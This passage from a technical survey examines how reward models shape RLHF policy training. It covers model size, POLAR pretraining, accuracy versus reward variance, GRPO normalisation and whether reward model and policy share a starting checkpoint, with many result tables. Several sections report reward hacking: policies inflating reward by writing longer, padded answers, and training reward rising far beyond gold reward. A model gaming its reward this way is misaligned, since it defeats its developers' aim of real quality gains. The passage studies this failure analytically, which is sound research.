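In other domains, the data mattered more than the starting model. When Malik and colleagues trained the 8B Llama on the Tulu data alone, it scored 75.4 on factuality and 76.2 on focus. With the Skywork data alone, the same model scored 62.5 and 92.3. For every starting model that the team also trained on each collection separately, combining the two gave the best average. A second pass through the data sometimes helped too, although the usual advice is to stop after one.

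In these experiments, going from 8B to 70B raised the average by 3.3 points for Llama Instruct and 4.0 for Tulu SFT. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of the pretrained 8B model raised it more, by 7.9 points, and the resulting reward model takes no more compute to run.

Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B, came first in the ranking that Malik and colleagues published in 2025. It averaged 84.1, ahead of two judges built on 70B and 72B models, which scored 80.5 and 82.1. An earlier Skywork reward model built on the same 8B Llama scored 73.1, so the 11-point gain probably came from better training data or methods. The Qwen3 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 78.4, below the Llama version, whereas Ahrabian and colleagues had found Qwen ahead of Llama in the earlier generation. Smaller versions did worse in both families, with 75.5 for Qwen3 4B and 74.7 for Llama 3.2 3B.

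### Size and the point where quality peaks

Accuracy on fixed answers doesn't measure how well a reward model works as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues measured this directly in the experiments behind their two laws, using reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In the reinforcement learning law, α, which sets the initial gain, was nearly the same for every reward-model size, while β, which sets how fast the losses grow, fell as reward models got larger. In the best-of-n law, both constants changed smoothly with size, and β again fell.

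The changes roughly follow the logarithm of size, so each doubling of the reward model's size lowers β by about the same amount. A small reduction in β can have a large effect. In the earlier invented example, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaked at 1.36, at a divergence of 7.4. If a larger reward model lowered β to 0.4, the gain would peak at 1.79, about a third higher, at a divergence of 20.

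Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in β as greater robustness. A larger reward model stays accurate on answers further from its training data, so the policy has to move further before serious errors appear. Since α hardly changes, a larger model would do little to reduce the errors that selection picks up from the start, even among familiar answers.

Larger reward models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones, roughly 2,000, before they did clearly better than guessing, but they generally improved faster after that. The researchers also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more data.

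The 2022 results may not extend to current practice. Every proxy was smaller than the 6B gold model that labelled its data, so the study can't show what happens when a reward model is more capable than its labeller. The largest proxy was also smaller than almost all the reward models that developers now use for chat assistants.

### From 7 to 72 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues tested a more recent range of sizes. They trained reward models from four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the same data:

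| Reward model | RewardBench | Harder chat |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 92.0 | 85.1 |
| 14B | 93.2 | 87.7 |
| 32B | 93.6 | 89.0 |
| 72B | 95.2 | 89.7 |

The 72B model made about 40% fewer errors than the 7B model, though the overall difference looks small. Smaller models' scores also depended more on the style of an answer and less on its quality.

The team then used reward models across this range to train the same 7B policy. They judged the results with ArenaHard and with a style-controlled version of it that corrects for features such as length. The 72B reward model produced the best policy under style control. With the 7B reward model, the two scores differed widely, and the training curves showed that the policy was raising its reward mainly by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B reward model.

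The policy trained with the 72B reward model also scored about 3% higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition than the one trained with the 7B model. On programming tests, the difference was at most 1%. Less padding probably explains much of the gain in mathematics, as in Nvidia's full pipeline.

Other safeguards can partly make up for a small reward model's weakness. With the 7B reward model and a weak KL penalty, training stayed stable for 350 steps. Averaging the loss within each answer first, so that long answers did not dominate, extended this to 550 steps, and limiting the rewards to between −1 and 1 extended it to 950. The ordinary ArenaHard score rose from 46.6 to 48.7 and then 50.8, but the style-controlled score rose from 43.1 to 46.6 and then fell to 45.8, so the last improvement may have been mostly style. With the 72B reward model, training was stable without any of these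 measures, and the results were about as good or slightly better.

Work from 2026 also finds that increasing size helps among smaller reward models. In *CodeScaler* (2026), policies trained with programming reward models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters averaged 35.4, 37.2 and 38.6 on coding tests. Specialisation mattered more than size, though, since a general 8B Skywork reward model gave only 29.3. For reward models that write a verdict, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports that larger ones helped a 4B policy, although an 8B judge that reasoned first slightly outperformed a 14B one.

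A large reward model adds less computation to training than its size suggests, because it only scores finished answers. As a rule of thumb, a network needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes or generates, and about six for each token it trains on. An 8B policy therefore needs about 64 billion operations per token to generate an answer and train on it, and a 72B reward model needs about 144 billion to score it. But Nvidia's reward model normally processes only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. If reasoning makes up nine tenths of the text, scoring takes less than a quarter as much computation as generating the text and training on it. Skipping the reasoning doesn't reduce the memory needed to hold the reward model's 72 billion parameters.

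### Pretraining made for reward models

All these reward models start from networks that learned to predict text. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, add a second pretraining stage that teaches a network to compare policies. They call the method POLAR (policy discriminative learning). It needs no human labels:

1. Two different language models, drawn at random from a large pool, answer the same prompt. The first writes two answers, A₁ and A₂, and the second writes one, B₁.
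2. The reward model reads the prompt with A₁ and A₂, then the prompt with A₁ and B₁, and gives each pair a score.
3. Training raises the score of the pair from the same model above that of the mixed pair, using the familiar Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B₁))

The idea comes from the closed-form optimum of KL-penalised training. Rearranging it gives r(x, y) = λ log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a constant for each prompt. The reward that produces a desired policy π* therefore measures how π* differs from the reference model. A network that can identify which policy an answer resembles can, in principle, reward resemblance to any policy the developer chooses.

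A network might recognise an answer's source by its verbal habits without learning to judge quality, so a second stage uses human rankings of three answers from one model. The best answer serves as a reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best answer as closer to the reference than the worst one is. After training, POLAR still needs a reference answer for every prompt, unlike an ordinary reward model.

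Dou and colleagues built POLAR reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, starting from InternLM2.5 models. On tests of human preference, the 7B version beat WorldPM, a 72B reward model, by an average of 5.8 points. Its accuracy on creative writing was 85.5%, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier model. The team then used PPO to train four policies and averaged each policy's results on 20 standard tests. Training with the 7B POLAR model raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 47.4 to 56.3, while training with WorldPM raised it to 49.6. Qwen2.5 32B's average rose from 64.5 to 70.5 with POLAR and to 67.2 with WorldPM.

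The comparison with WorldPM during policy training is not quite fair, because only POLAR had reference answers to work from. A further experiment on an 8B InternLM3 policy, which averaged 56.5 before training, separates the two effects:

| Reward model used in training | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| With reference answers, no POLAR pretraining | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| With reference answers and POLAR pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

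POLAR pretraining added 3.2 points at 1.8B and 2.4 at 7B, more than the reference answers did at either size. It also helped more than increasing the model size from 1.8B to 7B, since the 1.8B model with this pretraining beat the 7B model without it. Supervised fine-tuning of the same policy on the reference answers left its average at 56.4, so the gains don't come simply from training it on good answers.

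In tests with models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the pretraining loss fell smoothly with size, by about 3% for each doubling. But that loss measures how well a model distinguishes policies, and a model that does this better may not agree better with people. The 1.8B and 7B versions performed about equally well on human preference tests. Policies trained with the 7B version still scored higher, by 3.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only about 0.6 for Qwen2.5 7B and InternLM3 8B.

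## Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

A more accurate reward model doesn't reliably train a better policy. Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, but accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly if it gives almost the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write. Accuracy still matters, mainly because less accurate reward models are easier to exploit in long training runs.

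*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that reward models of similar accuracy could produce markedly different policies, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

### Ranking and separation

For a given prompt, accuracy is the probability that the reward model and the gold reward put a pair of answers in the same order. Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the policy's own answers:

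Var(x) = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²]

Here y is an answer from the policy, and r̄(x) is the average score of the policy's answers to prompt x. The variance equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independent answers.

As an invented example, suppose a policy has four possible answers to a prompt, and two reward models, Wide and Narrow, score them:

| Answer | Probability under the policy | Wide's score | Narrow's score |
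|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 40% | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| C | 29.9% | −0.4 | 0.98 |
| D (worst) | 0.1% | −1 | −1 |

Both reward models rank all six pairs correctly and use the full range from −1 to 1, but Wide's reward variance is 0.295 and Narrow's is 0.004. Narrow's variance is so low because nearly all of its range separates D from the other answers, and the policy writes D only once in a thousand attempts.

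### Why low variance slows training

In policy-gradient training, the average push on answer A is its probability times how far its score is above the average. This is 0.21 under Wide and 0.0036 under Narrow, nearly 60 times smaller. When every likely answer scores close to the average, all the pushes are close to zero, and so is the gradient.

A small gradient would do little harm if it grew quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't, because low variance also makes the higher-order derivatives of the objective small. Their first theorem sets a minimum training time:

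time to raise the average reward by γ ≥ constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is measured under the starting policy and averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies to gains in any reward, including the gold reward. The constant depends on γ, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. If the constant stays the same, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. The difference in variance between Wide and Narrow would raise it about fourfold. The theorem gives only a lower limit on training time, so high variance does not guarantee fast training.

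This theorem covers language models that generate text one token at a time, with or without a KL penalty. It assumes infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. In theory, the network's outputs could become more sensitive to changes in its weights during training, which would offset some of the harm.

### Perfect rankings can train arbitrarily slowly

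The next theorem uses a simplified "tabular" policy, in which each answer has its own adjustable number, so what the policy learns about one answer doesn't carry over to similar ones. For any starting policy of this kind, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve it, while training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers in the wrong order can improve it quickly.

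The slow reward model scores all the likely answers almost equally, as Narrow does. The fast one scores a single good answer far above the rest and ranks nearly all the others in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy is at most 0.2%. Training with it takes time roughly inversely proportional to how often the starting policy writes the good answer, if the KL penalty is weak enough.

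This theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful. Its general version covers almost any two accuracy levels, so at nearly every level some reward models improve a policy quickly and others slowly. The extreme examples are also artificial, because nobody would train a reward model that gets 99.8% of pairs wrong.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose a weaker policy writes D half the time and splits the other half equally among A, B and C. Narrow's variance rises to 0.99, above Wide's 0.59, because D is now common and Narrow separates it sharply from the others. Narrow would be the better choice until the policy stopped writing D.

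Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this, again for tabular policies. They construct two reward models, each giving 1 to a different good answer and −1 to all other answers. They also define two groups of policies that start with the same average gold reward. Policies in the first group often produce the first good answer and almost never the second, while policies in the second group do the opposite. Each reward model trains one group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly, so a single leaderboard can't rank reward models correctly for every policy.

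### Six reward models for one Pythia policy

To test the theory, the team fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on example answers and used a strong public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They then trained five reward models on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Some prompts had on-policy preference pairs, written by the Pythia policy, and the rest had off-policy pairs taken from UltraFeedback's stored answers. ArmoRM labelled every pair.

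A sixth reward model had perfect accuracy but low variance. The researchers made it by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the training prompts, which left every ranking unchanged.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
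| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Before measuring variance, the researchers scaled each model's scores to a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. The variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of a model's total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. About three quarters of ArmoRM's variance comes from differences between prompts, which can't help a policy choose among answers to one prompt.

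The team trained the policy with RLOO three times for each reward model. The perfectly accurate, low-variance model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell.

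After one epoch, which here covers half the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Off-policy accuracy had a correlation of −0.51. A measure that averages variance with both kinds of accuracy did best, at 0.94. The team repeated the experiment with a 1B Pythia policy in several versions:

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
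|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Pythia 1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B, different score scaling | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The headline correlation for variance is much stronger than any of the repeats. Each row covers only six reward models, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Variance alone exceeds that threshold only in the first row. The combined measure does better in the repeats, which suggests that a good reward model needs both properties.

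A plausible explanation for the weak result after fine-tuning on UltraFeedback is that the policy's own answers then resembled the stored ones, so the five trained reward models had similar variances, all between 0.69 and 0.76. Differences that small make any correlation hard to detect.

Razin and colleagues point out that the negative correlations for accuracy also depend on which reward models they included. Among the five trained on Pythia 2.8B's data, on-policy accuracy and variance rise together, so comparing those five can't show which of the two matters. Only the sixth model separates their effects. It is artificial and gave the policy almost no signal on half of its prompts. This result shows that accuracy isn't enough, but it doesn't show how often ordinary reward models have this problem.

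The experiment also shows why accuracy on stored answers can mislead. The reward model with no on-policy training data was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback's pairs but the least accurate on the policy's own answers, which are the only ones it scores during reinforcement learning. Reward models of this type trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. These results fit Anthropic's and Meta's practice of collecting new comparisons as the policy changes.

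### Public reward models and six policies

A second experiment used four public reward models and six policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The team trained each policy for two epochs and measured the gain in gold reward:

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B, SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
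| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model varied from policy to policy, as the theory predicts. But GRM-Llama, which had the highest RewardBench score of the four (90.9), also gave the largest average gain for four of the six policies. For the last policy in the table, the differences are within the variation between runs. Choosing a reward model by its RewardBench score would have worked fairly well here, though not always. With GRPO instead of RLOO, GRM-Llama gave the Pythia 1B policy the smallest gain of the four, 0.067, compared with 0.131 for GRM-Gemma.

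A reward model with high variance but low accuracy also worked poorly. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies, and each policy's training reward rose the most with it. But it ranked only 64% to 68% of the policies' own answer pairs correctly, while the other reward models ranked at least 70% correctly. With the 3B Llama SFT policy, the training reward rose by 0.870 but the gold reward rose by only 0.243, the smallest gold gain from any reward model for that policy.

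### Can rescaling the scores fix the problem?

Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that such rescaling did not change the trends. They explain that when the true gradient is tiny, an estimate from a few samples may be mostly noise, which rescaling also amplifies. The optimiser probably matters too, because they used Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. With Adam, multiplying all the rewards by the same number mostly weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward.

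For the last row of the correlation table, the researchers used a different kind of scaling. They divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average variance within a prompt, so that all the models had the same average variance. Under the first theorem, the minimum time should then be the same for each. Variance on the original scale still had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain in the training reward, but only 0.28 with the gain in gold reward. The original measure therefore seems to capture something besides scale, perhaps how much a model's separation of answers varies between prompts.

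GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which rescales the scores separately for each prompt. This would remove Narrow's disadvantage in the invented example. A group of eight answers has a 99% chance of not including D. Without D, Narrow's scores of 1, 0.99 and 0.98 are evenly spaced, as are Wide's scores of 1, 0.3 and −0.4, so after division the gaps in the two sets are identical.

This helps only if Narrow's tiny score gaps reflect real differences in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on two prompts, and the standard deviation of true quality is 1 on the first prompt and 0.1 on the second. Noise then makes up about 1% of the variance on the first prompt and half of it on the second, but GRPO gives both prompts equal weight. In the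 paper's experiments with a Bradley–Terry-style reward, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the diversity of answers. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, the minimum error in that prompt's estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of those rewards. If the variance halves, the minimum error doubles, and a developer would have to sample twice as many answers to bring it back down.

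*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation. It argues that a prompt's reward variance indicates how sharply the training objective curves there, so the division gives larger steps where the objective is smooth and smaller ones where it is sharp. The paper proves that this speeds up training under certain conditions, including that updates for one prompt don't interfere too much with others. Both views can be right, and the division looks riskiest when a learned reward model gives noisy, tightly clustered scores.

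Developers could instead try to train reward models that score answers further apart. Razin and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the loss, like the one Meta used for Llama 2 and later dropped. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) derives the margin from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. But Razin and colleagues consider the best way to increase reward variance an open question.

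Another option is to change the prompts. For tasks with automatic checks, *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that drop prompts the policy nearly always or nearly never solves, or that sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance. The paper extends the idea to instruction following, where a language model scores answers against a rubric.

### Some ranking errors help

A year later, much the same Princeton group showed in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) that another weakness of accuracy is that it counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. An error about an answer the policy almost never writes has little effect. Misranking two answers that both score below the policy's average is usually harmless too, because training makes both less likely.

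Some reward model errors even speed up training. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 0.1% of the time, a mediocre one 93.9% of the time and a bad one 6% of the time, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. Training on these rewards first makes the excellent answer rarer, because the far more common mediocre answer also scores above average and takes probability from both of the others. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent answer scores above average, and its probability rises from the start.

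This example also shows the limits of reward variance as a predictor. The initial variance is 0.18 under the true rewards and only 0.004 under the mistaken ones, yet the policy reaches the excellent answer faster under the mistaken ones. Under the true rewards, the variance collapses once the policy writes the mediocre answer almost every time. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. They assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a neural network. They also assume that the answers have nothing in common, and a mediocre answer that resembles the excellent one may not cause any delay.

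The team then tested a "harm-aware" version of accuracy, which ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the policy's average. They trained four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, each with 13 public reward models, and again used ArmoRM as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations for every version stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. This is stronger evidence against relying on accuracy than the Pythia experiment, because the team used more reward models and did not build any of them to make accuracy fail. *R-Align* (2026) reports similarly weak correlations, from 0.22 to 0.38, for judges that write their verdicts.

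### Where accuracy does count

Accuracy matters most in best-of-n. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best of the n answers, however close together its scores are, so Wide and Narrow would make the same choices.

Even for best-of-n, a reward model has to be accurate at comparing answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) warns that a judge's scores can agree well with the true scores overall because they reflect which prompts tend to get good answers, even if they barely distinguish between answers to the same prompt. The paper suggests that the same weakness would affect reinforcement learning, but does not test this.

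A reward model's accuracy matters more the longer reinforcement learning lasts. Razin and colleagues measured their main correlations after one epoch, when speed counts most and the policy has had little time to exploit the reward model's errors. They also found that accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence from the starting policy. A developer with plenty of computing power might therefore prefer a more accurate reward model, even if the policy improves more slowly. When building Nvidia's pipeline, Wang and colleagues found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily produce a better policy, and that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more.

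How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the policy's results also depends on the benchmark used to measure accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same 8B Tulu 3 policy with GRPO. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) similarly reports that its benchmark of personal preferences predicts the results of best-of-n and PPO much better than other benchmarks do. Both papers tested their own benchmarks on the kind of task those benchmarks were built for.

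Shang and colleagues also found that accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, was a much weaker predictor of the gains than accuracy on the training prompts. Unlike accuracy on a policy's own answers, reward variance can be measured without new preference labels. Razin and colleagues estimated it from ten answers to each of 500 prompts, which takes far less computation than a full training run.

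## Should the reward model and the policy start from the same model?

Starting both models from the same fine-tuned model seems to help when the policy trains with PPO. In the main experiment on this question, policies improved less than half as much as usual when their reward models started from a differently fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, although those reward models scored higher on RewardBench 2. There is much less evidence that the two models need to come from the same family.

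### What the reward model has to know

Meta started its Llama 2 reward models from chat versions of the same model to give them the policy's knowledge. According to *Llama 2*, a mismatch between the two models' knowledge could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations (confident false statements).

Suppose a user asks when a minor poet was born, and the policy's guesses are right 20% of the time. A reward model that has learned the year might give 1 to a right answer, −1 to a wrong one and 0 to "I don't know". Guessing then earns −0.6 on average, so training teaches the policy to answer "I don't know". A reward model that hasn't learned the year can't tell right guesses from wrong ones. If it has learned that people usually prefer specific answers, it might give every guess 0.5, and training would teach the policy to guess.

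This argument supports using a reward model with at least as much knowledge as the policy, but the two don't have to start from the same model. A larger model from another family could have more knowledge. Two copies of the same model probably both lack the poet's birth year and may share other errors from pretraining. Meta gives the argument as a reason for its design but doesn't compare the design with one that uses a different starting model.

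Starting from the same model also avoids a mismatch between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, since each model family has its own. In PPO, the value network makes an estimate at each of the policy's tokens, which is awkward if it started as a copy of a reward model built for different tokens. The tokenizer matters less with RLOO and GRPO, which have no value network. A program can turn the finished answer back into text and split it again for the reward model.

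### A shared start does not last

The policy changes during training, so a reward model that matched it at first can become less accurate at judging its answers. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of its chat model. Before each new round of tuning, it gathered comparisons of answers from the latest versions, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on kinds of answers it was not trained on.

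However, Meta's training data also included public comparisons of other models' answers. Meta first used these to get started, and kept them because they did no visible harm and might make reward hacking harder.

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, show that a reward model can be unreliable even when it starts from the same model as the policy. They built policies and reward models from Llama 2 7B and trained them on questions and answers from Stack Exchange. The reward models did well on stored answers. But when people compared two of the policies' answers to 1,000 prompts, the best reward model disagreed with them on 35% to 40% of the pairs. Some of this disagreement is probably noise in the human judgements, since InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with one another 27% of the time.

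Removing the prompts that caused these disagreements improved the trained policy. An automatic version of this filter looks for answers that the reward model misjudges and weights each error by how likely the policy is to write that answer. Filtering prompts this way improved results by 4.5%.

### Seventeen reward models for one policy

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 predicts the results of PPO. They trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B after SFT, with each of 17 reward models and averaged each resulting policy's scores on nine standard tests. The policy scored 54.1 before this training. The Allen Institute's DPO version of the model, trained on the Tulu preference data, scored 60.3.

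The team also tested the reward models with best-of-n, using 16 answers per prompt from the same SFT policy. The best-of-16 scores below come from a different set of tests, so they cannot be compared with the PPO scores.

| Reward model's starting model | Preference data | Number of reward models | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
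| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, with labels deliberately reversed | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

With each of the nine reward models in the first row, the policy scored about as well as the DPO version, although the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores ranged over almost 19 points. The best PPO result, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, started from Llama 3.1 Instruct and raised the policy's score by 0.4 points.

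That same reward model came first in best-of-16. Over a larger set of 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the best-of-16 result. Among the 14 reward models in the table with unreversed labels, the same correlation, calculated from the published scores, is 0.66 for best-of-16 and −0.72 for PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers who use PPO to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

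### Which mismatch did the damage?

The less successful reward models differed from the policy in two ways. Some had a different starting model, while others had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO. A few of the 17 runs allow a fairly clean comparison, because their reward models had the same learning rate and made one pass through the data:

| Starting model | Preference data | Policy's score after PPO |
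|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.5 and 60.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 54.5 and 55.8 |

Changing only the starting model lowered scores by 3.1 to 3.9 points with the Tulu data, and by 4.6 to 5.9 points with both datasets. Changing only the data lowered them by 1.0 to 1.8 points. The datasets differ in more than their prompts, since the Skywork collection is smaller and has different answers and labels. The Tulu collection also includes answers from the Tulu SFT model, so its reward models were trained partly on the policy's own outputs.

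The experiment doesn't show that the two models need the same pretraining. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both come from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so the reward models in these runs differed only in their later training. All 17 used the policy's tokenizer because the team found it complicated to combine different ones, which ruled out Qwen and Gemma reward models. The starting checkpoints didn't have to match exactly either. Two of the nine successful reward models started from Tulu 3's final checkpoint, which had already been through DPO and reinforcement learning, and they brought the SFT policy to 59.8 and 59.9.

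It is also unclear why the mismatch hurt. The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among the policy's early answers in best-of-16, so poor judgement of those answers can't be the reason. A late collapse from reward hacking is an unlikely cause, since the team reported each policy's best checkpoint. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

Three other explanations seem possible. The value network may have been a poor fit if it started from the reward model, as is usual in PPO. The Llama-based reward models may have given the policy's likely answers very similar scores. Razin and colleagues proved that this can slow training even when the reward model ranks answers perfectly. Or the reward models may have rewarded a style that didn't suit the policy.

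Malik and colleagues found some evidence that reward models built from different starting models prefer different answers. They had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own starting model, or a closely related one, higher than other reward models did. The preference was slight but statistically significant, and it appeared regardless of which preference data the reward model was trained on. A Llama-based reward model may therefore favour answers that resemble Llama Instruct's, but the team did not test whether this caused the poor PPO results.

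The size of the effect is uncertain because the evidence comes from only three Llama-based reward models and one policy. A developer using PPO still has good reason to train a reward model from the policy's own SFT checkpoint and compare it with any downloaded one.

### Pairs from different families

Dou and colleagues provide a broader comparison in their experiments on POLAR. As well as their own reward models, they used five conventional ones to train four policies with PPO. The table shows how many points each policy gained on average over 20 standard tests:

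| Reward model | InternLM3 8B policy | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy | Qwen2.5 32B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Skywork, 8B (Llama 3.1) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Skywork, 27B (Gemma 2) | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| WorldPM, 72B (Qwen2.5) | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.7 |

Some reward models were better than others for every policy, and whether the reward model and policy came from the same family made little visible difference. The Qwen-based WorldPM gave all four policies their largest gain and helped the InternLM policy slightly more than either Qwen policy. The Llama-based Skywork model helped the smaller Qwen policy more than the Llama policy. The InternLM reward models helped the InternLM policy more than they helped the others, but that policy gained more from the Gemma and Qwen reward models.

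The reward models also differed in size and preference data, which could hide a modest advantage from a shared start. Skywork built its 8B reward model on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same checkpoint used as the Llama policy. That policy still gained slightly more from the larger Gemma and Qwen reward models, which suggests that a larger reward model from another family can do as well as one built from the policy's own checkpoint. This is weaker evidence than the Tulu experiment, in which the reward models were all about the same size and some were trained on the same preference data.

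*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) compares scorers from the policy's own family and from other families more directly, though the scorers are not reward models. The method rewards a policy for writing text to which another language model assigns high probability. Gorbett and Shirazi trained a Qwen2.5 policy with 0.5 billion parameters, using each of eight scorers in turn. When the scorer was a copy of the policy, the trained policy beat the untrained one in 63.0% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. The trained policy's win rate was 70.0% with a Gemma scorer of about 4 billion parameters and 55.8% with a scorer that had random weights.

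Gorbett and Shirazi argue that a scorer from the same family as the policy can only reinforce outputs that are already likely under the policy. The Gemma scorer was also about eight times larger than the policy, although a Qwen scorer three times the policy's size brought no further gain. A trained reward model has learned from preferences as well as text, so the argument applies less strongly to it.

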